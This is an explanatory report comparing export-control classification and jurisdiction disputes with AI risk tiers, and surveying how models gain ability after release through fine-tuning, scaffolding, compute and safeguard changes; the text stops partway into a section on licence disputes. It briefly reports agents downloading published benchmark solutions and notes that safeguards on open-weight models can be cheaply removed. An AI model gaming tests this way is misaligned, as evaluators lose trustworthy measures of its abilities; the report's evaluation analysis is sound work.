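# Keeping AI risk classifications current: what export controls teach

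## How export controls classify items, and why a classification goes out of date

Export controls are laws that forbid people to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad without a government's permission. Dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses, are harder cases than tanks and bombs. For example, a frequency changer that sets the speed of a factory motor can also drive a uranium centrifuge. Governments use control lists that describe these items mostly by their technical characteristics. An exporter has to work out which entry, if any, fits its product. That decision is the classification, and it largely determines which sales need a licence.

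Governments and AI companies have begun to sort AI models in a similar way, into risk tiers that carry different duties. But a model can gain abilities after it is assigned to a tier, so its tier can become outdated. Export control officials have dealt with this problem for decades. As products change, buyers find new uses for them, and other technology advances, officials reclassify items by moving them from one entry to another, sometimes promptly and sometimes years late.

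### From an international list to national law

The broadest international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Japan, India, Russia and every EU country but Cyprus. China is not a member. By its own account, the Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export control committee, which dissolved in March 1994. Its members keep a Munitions List of 22 main entries, for items specially designed for military use, and a List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. The Arrangement makes all its decisions by consensus, but each state decides alone whether to license a given export. Smaller groups keep comparable lists for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology.

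A Wassenaar entry does not bind exporters until a state writes it into its own law. The members amend the lists every year, and the date a change takes effect may vary from state to state, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. In the United States, adopting the changes is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use controls and maintains the Commerce Control List. This can take more than a year. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) put into force in March 2021 a set of changes that the members had agreed in December 2019.

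National lists can also cover more items than the international one. When Wassenaar dropped certain software and technology for aircraft control systems, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) kept controlling them on its own authority. The European Union combines the international groups' lists in Annex I of its dual-use regulation. The regulation binds exporters in every member state directly, but national authorities issue most of the licences. Annex I and the Commerce Control List share a numbering scheme, so an exporter can usually look up the same code in both, though the entries sometimes differ in scope.

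The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* explains that the State Department licenses items on the US Munitions List, which covers most arms, under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones under the Export Controls Act of 2018. State bases its licence requirement on what the article is, so nearly everything on the Munitions List needs a licence wherever it goes, with limited exemptions for close allies. Commerce also considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A company that makes a Munitions List item must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee even if it never exports anything. Which list a product belongs on can make a large financial difference, and the two departments have often disagreed about it.

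### One entry taken apart

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. For example, 4A003 covers powerful digital computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains the code. The 4 is the category for computers, one of ten categories. The A is the product group for equipment, assemblies and components. (B stands for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means technical knowledge.) The remaining digits fall in a range that shows the main reason for control. Numbers from 000 to 099 indicate national security, 100 to 199 missile technology, and 990 to 999 mostly anti-terrorism controls that the United States applies alone. An entry can have several reasons for control, but the number reflects only the highest-ranking one.

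The substance of the entry lies in its lettered paragraphs. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text as it stood in August 2026, paragraph 4A003.b covers digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS. This is the control parameter, the measurable property that decides whether the entry covers an item. To compute it, an exporter takes each processor's peak rate R of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by a weight W of 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, and adds up the results:

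APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

A machine with 500 ordinary processors, each peaking at 0.4 trillion operations per second, scores 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60, so the paragraph does not cover it. Adding another 100 of these processors raises the score to 72, and the paragraph then covers the machine.

The exporter then checks the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. Computers under 4A003.b are labelled "NS Column 1", where NS stands for national security. The label refers to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with a row for each country. If the destination's row has a mark in that column, the sale needs a licence. In the same entry, crime control applies to computers for fingerprint equipment, and regional stability applies to machines that contain advanced AI chips.

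The licence exceptions, which come last, are standing permissions for sales that would otherwise need a licence. The exception for shipments worth up to $5,000 does not cover computers under 4A003.b, but another exception, named after the performance measure, covers them if the destination and buyer meet its conditions.

A computer that scores between 0.0128 and 70 falls into a milder entry, 4A994, which carries only anti-terrorism controls. A product that falls under the Commerce regulations but fits no entry gets the label EAR99. Most sales of EAR99 goods need no licence, though the buyer or the intended use can make one necessary.

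An item's classification can stay the same while the government's willingness to license it changes. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved applications to sell certain AI chips to China and Macau to case-by-case review, provided the chips stayed below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The chips kept their classification and still needed a licence, but the odds of getting one changed.

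### Measured values and design intent

Paragraph 4A003.b classifies computers by a number, but other entries depend on what the maker intended. ECCN 3A611.a covers electronic equipment that is "specially designed" for a military application and not described in any other military entry. It contains no performance figure, so a slow computer built for a military application can fall under it while a much faster office computer does not.

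"Specially designed" has a legal definition in two steps. The first covers an item if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that the entry describes, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a controlled item. The second releases some of those parts and accessories. For example, it releases ordinary screws, parts with the same function, performance and fit as one already in production for uncontrolled goods, and parts whose development records show that they were meant for both controlled and uncontrolled products. Tests cannot show what a part was developed for or which products it has been used in, because that evidence is in design files and sales histories.

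Some entries mix the two approaches. In the August 2026 text of ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, a chip below a certain performance score is not controlled if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Two chips with the same score can therefore be classified differently because of how their makers market them.

Neither approach is clearly better. With a measured threshold, different people can independently reach the same answer, and a company can tell how a product will be classified before building it. But the company can also design the product to fall just under the threshold, and the threshold goes out of date. An entry based on design intent has no threshold to update, but it misses products made for a harmless purpose that turn out to be very good at a harmful one. That gap matters a great deal for general-purpose AI models, because hardly anyone builds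 them for the dangerous tasks that worry governments most.

### Three ways a correct classification goes wrong

An exporter can classify a product correctly and find a year later that the classification is no longer correct, or that it is still correct under the rules but no longer reflects how dangerous the product is. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

A classification can go out of date because the item changes. ECCN 3A225 covers frequency changers that deliver at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power, run at 600 hertz or more, and control frequency to better than 0.2 per cent. Under a note to the entry, exporters must take account of software limits as well as hardware ones. A unit whose software caps it at 500 hertz therefore belongs in 3A999, whose own licence requirements name only Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. New software that removes the cap moves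 the same hardware into 3A225, where nuclear non-proliferation controls apply to far more countries. Whoever removes the cap knows that the item has changed, and only that product needs to be classified again.

**The use changes.** For years, US controls on advanced AI chips depended on the country a chip was sent to. But a Chinese company that cannot import the chips can rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere, without any chip crossing a controlled border. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US response, a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS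 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

In this case the chip has not changed, and ECCN 3A090 describes it as well as before. The danger now comes from a use that the old controls did not cover, and measuring the chip again would not have revealed it. The chip's maker may be among the last to find out, because it is the data centre's operator who knows the customers.

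A classification can go out of date when technology or markets change. For example, ECCN 3A002 used to cover signal generators, which produce radio signals for testing other equipment, if they could switch frequency in less than 312 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Such speed was considered a sign of sensitive equipment. After the Wi-Fi standard for consumer products expanded in the band between 5 and 6 gigahertz, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the limit as obsolete in its 2013 rule. The same rule ended a control on certain ion implanters, machines for making memory chips, because factories everywhere could already buy equivalent ones. It also ended the use of "system gates" to rate programmable chips, a measure the bureau now called arbitrary.

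Sometimes a change in technology leaves an entry too vague rather than too broad. One entry on jet engine technology referred to "hollow" fan blades, but manufacturers had begun filling blades with metal foam and honeycomb to save weight. In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that without a definition of "hollow" it was difficult to tell which blades the entry covered. Occasionally, regulators have to replace the measure itself. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the Adjusted Peak Performance formula, which replaced an older measure of computing speed and its unit.

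In none of these cases had an exporter changed a product or sold it for a new purpose. The control list entry was out of date, and only a government can rewrite it. Until it does, rechecking a product, however carefully, gives the same outdated classification.

### The same problem in AI risk tiers

A risk tier is a category of AI model or system that carries a fixed set of duties or restrictions, much as an ECCN carries licence requirements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. AI companies base their own tiers more on tests of what a model can do. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the export control list, creating ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.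 Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up a working model. That May, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

All three kinds of change affect AI models. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than the original training took, changes the item because it alters the weights. Removing safeguards also changes the item. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or adding classifiers that block requests. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes or work with copies of itself, and it can make the same weights much more capable. New scaffolding changes the item if the tier applies to the whole system, but changes only the use if the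 tier applies to the weights alone. The world around the model also changes, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. A threshold set in FLOP then misses models as capable as some it used to catch.

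## How an AI system's capabilities change after release

A model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. After release, it can still gain or lose ability without more pretraining. People can fine-tune it, connect it to tools, run it in better scaffolding, let it work for longer, combine it with other models or change its safeguards. Researchers measured many of these effects in 2025 and 2026 and found that some changes made no difference, while others let a model finish tasks several times as long as those it could finish before.

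### Who can change a model, and who would notice

How an AI system's capabilities change after release depends mostly on who holds the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor use, limit it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the copy can change it in any way and share the result, and the developer may never find out.

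With a hosted model, the picture varies by type of change.

| Change | Who can make it on a hosted model | What the developer sees | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer, and customers if it offers them the service | The training data and the new version | Yes, by going back to the old weights |
| Tool access | The developer or a customer | The model's requests to the tools, but not always what the tools do | Only for its own tools, unless it blocks the customer |
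| Scaffolding | The developer or a customer | Requests and answers, but not the customer's software | Only for its own scaffolding, unless it blocks the customer |
| More compute per task | Anyone who pays, up to the developer's limits | How much each customer uses | Yes, by lowering the limits |
| Combining models | The developer or a customer | Only its own model's share of the work | Only for its own systems, unless it blocks the customer |
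| Safeguards | The developer, and sometimes customers through fine-tuning | Its own changes, and any misuse that its monitoring catches | Yes |

### Training compute as a common scale

Different changes help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Suppose developers train a model with compute C and then improve it by a method that uses less compute than retraining. If an unimproved model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

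One example is Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning added only about 0.1 per cent. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, or about 21 times as many, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. On those tests, the gain from fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing the number of training operations more than 20-fold. There was no significant gain in translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

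Most of the methods in the survey improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. If a gain equivalent to 20 times the training compute held for larger models, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ operations could match, in one domain, a model trained with 10²⁵, the EU's threshold.

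These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some comparisons, including this one, are between models from different developers. They also found that prompting a model to reason step by step gave smaller gains on newer models. The measure fails when the unimproved model cannot do the task at all. Forecasters still use the idea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" threefold yearly increase in effective training compute from such methods, but leaves it out of its main growth estimate. Most recent experiments compare scores directly, without converting them to equivalent training compute.

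### Fine-tuning

AI agents can now do much of the work of fine-tuning. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), researchers had agents improve base models, which have had little training beyond pretraining. Over 1,338 runs, the resulting models scored higher on average than the base models on all seven benchmark tests. In one run, the agent Claude Code raised a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.10 to 0.65 within four hours. Part of that gain may have come from teaching the model how to present its answers, since base models are poor at following instructions.

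Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a similar experiment with earlier agents, almost all the resulting models scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. A model may score below chance because it has stopped answering in the required format, rather than because it has lost knowledge. Three of the weaker agents produced models that did about as well overall as the base models, or worse. Models fine-tuned on work done in one scaffold can also lose as much as 29 percentage points in another, according to a finding cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026).

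### Tools, scaffolding and combined models

Letting a model run its own code can greatly improve its performance. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on machine learning competitions. In one setup, the model read a description of the task and data and wrote a complete program as text. If the program failed, the model saw the error message and tried again. In the other, the model could open the files, run code and fix errors as it went. Both setups had a six-hour limit. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong open-weight models, did far better in the second setup, and even the weaker Gemma 4 improved. No other change in the study had as large an effect.

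Once the models had these tools, elaborate scaffolding added little. With GLM 5.2, one long session with a few simple tools won a medal in 62.5 per cent of the competitions, compared with 47.1 per cent for the best specialised scaffold. A 24-hour run cost about $12 in model use, plus $24 to $85 to rent the processor.

Researchers disagree about how much scaffolding, which many of them call a harness, matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They point to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9 per cent on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. On another coding test, GPT-5 scored 46 per cent in one scaffold and 12 per cent in another. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in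 three scaffolds, in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points.

Broader comparisons have found that changing the scaffold has a smaller effect on average. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two scaffolds. The range of effects between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the choice of scaffold moved the average score by less than one point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points.

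Liu and Han also ran the same model in the same scaffold again, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard coding tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on about 13 per cent of tasks, and repeating the run without switching changed about the same share. Some pairings of model and scaffold still stood out. The scaffold OpenCode trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one rival by 14 points with another model.

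These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Switching between two good scaffolds usually changes little, but a poorly suited scaffold can hide much of a model's ability. For a risk tier, a model's performance with its best scaffold matters more than its average across scaffolds, because someone who wants a dangerous result can try several and keep whichever works.

A developer can also try to train a scaffold's benefits into the weights, which turns a change in how people use the model into a change in the model itself. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models that learned from scaffolded models of the same size never matched their performance, though larger models and simpler scaffolds could narrow or close the gap.

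There is less evidence on combining models, and it is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search agent to a coding system raised scores by about 2 points. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of a model side by side, the medal rate was 52.4 per cent, no better than the 55.7 per cent for a single copy. When the copies could also send each other messages, the rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

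Developers can also improve a model by training it on another model's outputs. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations improved it as much as increasing its training compute about tenfold, while using about 2.5 per cent of the training compute. If the larger model is hosted, its developer may see only ordinary-looking questions.

### More compute at the time of use

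The simplest way to improve a model's results is to let it work for longer. Testers usually limit how long a model works by setting a maximum number of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

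In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit had a modest cost, about $10 on average and never more than $60.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For frontier models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

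The benefit of giving a model more tokens depends heavily on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models more tokens than published tests usually allow and averaged the gains.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
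| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual token limits are already generous. AISI found that increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on such tasks by about 25 per cent. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, the models barely improved with more than 600 times the usual limit, which shows that raising the limit has little effect on that benchmark.

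Other studies have also found that extra compute doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a limit of 5 million tokens gave two models almost no extra benefit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that in a cyberattack investigation test, extra compute often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key evidence. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

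The effects of scaffolding and compute are also hard to separate. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on a set of puzzle games also used more compute, so some of the apparent benefit of better scaffolding may come from the extra compute.

### Adding, weakening and removing safeguards

Safeguards mainly affect what a user can get out of a model and leave most of its underlying ability in place. The developer of a hosted model can tighten or loosen them at any time, sometimes without changing the weights. People can disagree about whether the safeguards are strong enough, as they did over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

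Anyone who holds open weights can remove the safeguards from their own copy, and the developer cannot repair that copy later. Toh and Jain estimate from studies of older models that this costs a few hundred dollars. Removing safeguards unlocks abilities that the developer had blocked, though it adds no new ones. If the model was placed in a lower risk tier because of its safeguards, that tier may then be too low.

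Customers can sometimes weaken a hosted model's safeguards through fine-tuning as well, though in that case the developer can detect the change and withdraw access. They can also do this by accident. Toh and Jain cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safeguards.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A tester tries a model with certain prompts, tools, scaffolding and compute limits. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the set-up that brings it out. Researchers call the second case under-elicitation. The best score in a test shows that the model can do at least that well, but someone else may get a higher score with a different set-up.

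This happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results, although the model's weights did not change. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts that the testers first published a score for the model in their own scaffold. The next week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that it did far better in Claude Code. They spent three days checking, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists the model at 77.78 per cent, at a total cost of $87.

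Testers sometimes accept a low estimate on purpose. In one set of cyber tests, AISI kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, knowing that both lowered scores. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the task lengths it uses to compare them. Such a test can rank models, but it cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold.

Even a generous token limit may be too low. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation group METR allowed 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in every scaffold, but warned that the two commercial scaffolds might have needed more.

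The lower bound holds only if the test is sound. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71 per cent of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted the best one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

Davidson and colleagues suggested starting protective measures below the level of ability that seems dangerous, as a safety buffer. Some developers try to allow for the possibility that their tests don't bring out a model's full abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it prepares its models with the tools and scaffolding an attacker might use today, but gives that developer a score of only 25 per cent for how it handles improvements after training.

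### Silent updates and old test results

The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, safeguards, standing instructions or tools without changing the product name. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines how such changes affect users. Update opacity occurs when even experts cannot tell why an updated model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the change. In other cases, users cannot get the record in time, or it is too technical to help them. People who have learned when to trust a system may keep relying on it in the same way after it changes.

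If a hosted model fails a task that it passed in March, the provider may have changed something, or the result may be chance, as it was for many tasks in Liu and Han's repeat runs. A tester without access to the March version may be unable to find out which.

A newer version of a model can also be worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set of tests, so an old score is not a reliable minimum for an updated model. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers disclose an update when its effects are large enough to change how far people should rely on the system. If providers announced every change, users would soon stop reading the notices.

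Open weights avoid this problem because a downloaded file doesn't change, so anyone can repeat a test on it years later. But as Toh and Jain point out, the result is weak evidence about the modified copies that other people make, and nobody has to test those copies before using them.

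## Who classifies an item, and how disputes are settled

Under US export controls, when a product changes, the company that sells it normally decides whether the old classification still fits. In this process, called self-classification, the company reads the lists, picks an entry and acts on its own answer. A company that is unsure can ask the Commerce Department which entry applies, or ask the State Department whether the item belongs on the Munitions List instead. Officials sometimes disagree about how to classify an item or which sales to license, and the two kinds of dispute follow separate procedures.

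### Companies decide first

Officials review only a small share of exports in advance. In 2005, only 1.5 per cent of exports of listed dual-use items, by value, had a licence, according to *Export Controls* (2007), testimony to a House subcommittee by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Exporters of the rest had to conclude that they did not need one.

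Companies do not always know which department controls an item. For *Export Controls* (2001), GAO interviewed 24 companies that exported missile-related items. An official at one believed that State controlled all such items, although Commerce controlled some. Another company applied to Commerce when unsure and expected officials there to pass the application on if necessary. Several could not tell what "specifically designed or modified" for a military application meant, so they applied to State whenever they had changed a product for military use. GAO chose the companies by the number of licence applications they had filed, so they probably knew the system better than most exporters.

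### Asking Commerce which entry applies

A company can ask the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify up to six items in one request. For each item, it has to send technical specifications, recommend an entry on the Commerce Control List and explain how the item fits it, or explain what is unclear if it cannot choose an entry. BIS answers with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), down to the paragraph, or with EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the export regulations but not on the list. *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a deadline of 14 calendar days. A company can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether a particular sale needs a licence and is likely to get one. BIS should answer within 30 days, but a favourable opinion does not oblige it to grant the licence later.

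A Commerce classification ruling identifies which Commerce entry fits an item, assuming that Commerce controls the item at all. Only State can decide whether an item belongs on the Munitions List, so a company with a Commerce ruling can still break State's rules. BIS explained this in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) and began printing a warning on every ruling.

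In 1995, Commerce ruled that a report on the crash of a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite needed no export licence. Commerce had not consulted State or Defense, and it later admitted that the crash report fell under State's control, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001). A congressional inquiry concluded that the case had harmed national security. In 1996 the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the President, told Commerce to refer classification requests to State and Defense if the item was designed for military use or derived from one that was. The two departments had two working days to reply, and were taken to agree if they did not.

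Commerce seldom made these referrals. It completed 12,457 requests in fiscal years 1998 to 2001 and made 40 referrals, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The departments agreed that State controlled the items in 12 of the 40 cases and that Commerce did in 9. Another 18 had to go through State's full procedure, and one company withdrew its request. Commerce officials thought they had to refer an item with military origins only if a company had recently adapted it for civilian use. Defense officials wanted to see every item with military origins, however old, and told GAO that such items made up most of the Commerce Control List.

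GAO also found 253 requests that Commerce had not referred although they appeared to meet its own criteria for referral. In 212 of these cases, Commerce issued no classification and told the company that State controlled the item or should review it. But nobody told State, and several of the companies then failed to register with it as the law required. Commerce classified the items in the other 41 cases, 37 of which fell in categories that appeared on both departments' lists.

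Proven mistakes were much rarer. In one, Commerce gave a company a classification that let it ship explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. A competitor that had been applying to State for licences to sell the same devices complained, and State ruled that the devices fell under its own controls. The Inspector General had earlier asked Defense analysts to recheck 103 items that Commerce had classified. The analysts disagreed with Commerce on five and could not judge another 20 because the files lacked documents. Commerce conceded that it was wrong about one of the five.

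These figures suggest an error rate of a few per cent at most. But about two-thirds of Commerce's rulings covered items that needed no licence for most destinations, so officials elsewhere had little chance of catching a mistake later.

A company that objects to a Commerce decision can appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, the Under Secretary's decision is final, and the original decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The company cannot appeal the list entry itself and can only ask BIS to amend the regulation.

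### Asking State whose list applies

If a company doubts which department controls its product, it can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments. The criteria in eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* include the product's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design, development and use. State must give the company a preliminary response within 10 working days. After 45 days without a final answer, the company can ask State to speed up the case. It can appeal the determination to a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, who has 30 days to decide, and then to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs.

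Companies can use the same procedure to ask State to remove an item from the Munitions List. State has to notify Congress at least 30 days before removing it, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*.

Disagreements between departments follow a separate process. Under the 1996 guidance, Commerce and Defense had 35 days to advise State, or 45 in extraordinary cases. State had to issue an initial determination by day 55 even if neither had responded. The determination became final unless one of them objected within five days. A department that objected could take the case to more senior officials at State and ultimately to the President. The whole process was supposed to take no more than 95 days.

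GAO checked how long the departments took between 1997 and 2001, and set Commerce's own rulings alongside.

| Task | Time allowed | Median time taken | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rules on a classification request | 14 days | 39 days | 13% |
| Commerce advises State on jurisdiction | Up to 45 days | 81 days | Under half |
| Defense advises State on jurisdiction | Up to 45 days | 69 days | Under half |
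| State rules on jurisdiction | 95 days | 118 days | 38% |

Staff shortages explain part of the delay. Defense had one official running its side of the process, and both Commerce and Defense put licence applications first. The departments were also waiting for one another. Commerce and Defense officials told GAO that they prioritised jurisdiction cases once State had issued its initial determination, because they then had only days to object. State preferred to wait for their advice before issuing it. When both departments sent advice, they disagreed with each other 35 per cent of the time, and in those cases State took a median of 51 extra days to decide.

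Delay costs the exporter money because an item generally stays under State's stricter rules until State decides otherwise. One company waited more than a year for a decision and could not compete for a large contract in China. State then ruled that the product fell under Commerce's rules, as it did in 36 per cent of the cases it decided in this period.

Skipping the consultation can be worse. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found two cases in which the State Department ruled incorrectly without consulting Commerce or Defense, at some expense to the exporters.

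### When both departments claim the same item

These procedures are based on the assumption that an item belongs on one list or the other. For its 2001 report, GAO tested that assumption on the 196 items that the United States had agreed to control as a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international group that tries to limit the spread of missiles. The auditors compared the group's list with both US lists and asked officials in each department which items they claimed. By law each item should have appeared on only one US list, but both departments claimed 47 of them, almost a quarter.

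One of the 47 was software that works out a missile's position from data recorded during its flight. It appeared on both lists in nearly the same words, and neither list made clear when each department's rules applied. Commerce officials thought State's rules covered such an item only if it was designed or modified specifically for military use. A senior State official answered that this test was for officials drawing up the Munitions List, and that exporters should treat any item on that list as subject to State's rules.

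The overlap had persisted partly because the State Department office that maintained the Munitions List had no formal part in reviewing Commerce's proposed changes, which a different State office handled. State had also not updated the list's missile section since the mid-1990s.

An exporter needed a licence to send a missile-related item to Canada if it followed the Munitions List, but not if it followed the Commerce list. State could rarely approve sales of such items to China, but Commerce sometimes could.

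A large enough dispute could stop the jurisdiction procedure. After Congress moved commercial satellites to State's list in 1999, the departments argued over which related parts had moved with them, and State put 33 requests on hold at the National Security Council's direction. Four companies told GAO that they were exporting their parts through State in the meantime, while a fifth was exporting through Commerce on Commerce's advice.

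In the 2007 testimony, GAO told Congress that until the departments resolved such disagreements, exporters would in effect choose which restrictions applied to them. Commerce and State had initially agreed to the 2001 recommendations but had not carried them out. The departments had also acted on little of what GAO recommended in 2002. The confusion also hurt law enforcement. In one case, agents carried out search warrants because Commerce had determined that some missile-related equipment needed a licence. Commerce then decided that it did not, and the investigators closed the case.

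GAO found that some exporters were confused and that different companies followed different rules for the same product, but its evidence does not show how many picked the easier department on purpose.

### What changed after 2007

A 2010 warning about Commerce Department classification rulings made it harder for companies to treat a ruling as proof that the State Department had no jurisdiction over an item. In 2013 the government adopted a two-step definition of "specially designed", which gave exporters a legal test for a phrase that had long lacked one.

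BIS also has a procedure for parts that narrowly miss one of the releases in that definition. For example, if a part performs exactly like one already in production for uncontrolled goods but differs slightly in shape, its maker can ask for confirmation that the difference is insignificant. Commerce, State and Defense all review the request, and the part is released from control only if all three agree. Otherwise the stricter classification stands. Each department must actively agree, whereas under the 1996 referral guidance silence counted as consent. This protects against careless releases, but it lets one department keep a harmless part under control.

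Companies now ask for fewer rulings. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), classification requests to BIS fell from 5,577 in 2013 to 3,700 in 2023, and the jurisdiction cases it reviewed fell from 1,203 to 191, while licence applications rose by 53 per cent. Clearer lists and State's transfer of many items to Commerce may have left companies with fewer questions. Some companies may also have stopped asking, as two told GAO in 2002 that they might. The 2025 audit dealt with staffing and licence reviews, so it does not show whether rulings have become faster or more accurate.

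### Disputes over a licence

A classification dispute is about what an item is, and the answer applies to every sale of it, while in a licence dispute the question is whether a particular buyer should get it.

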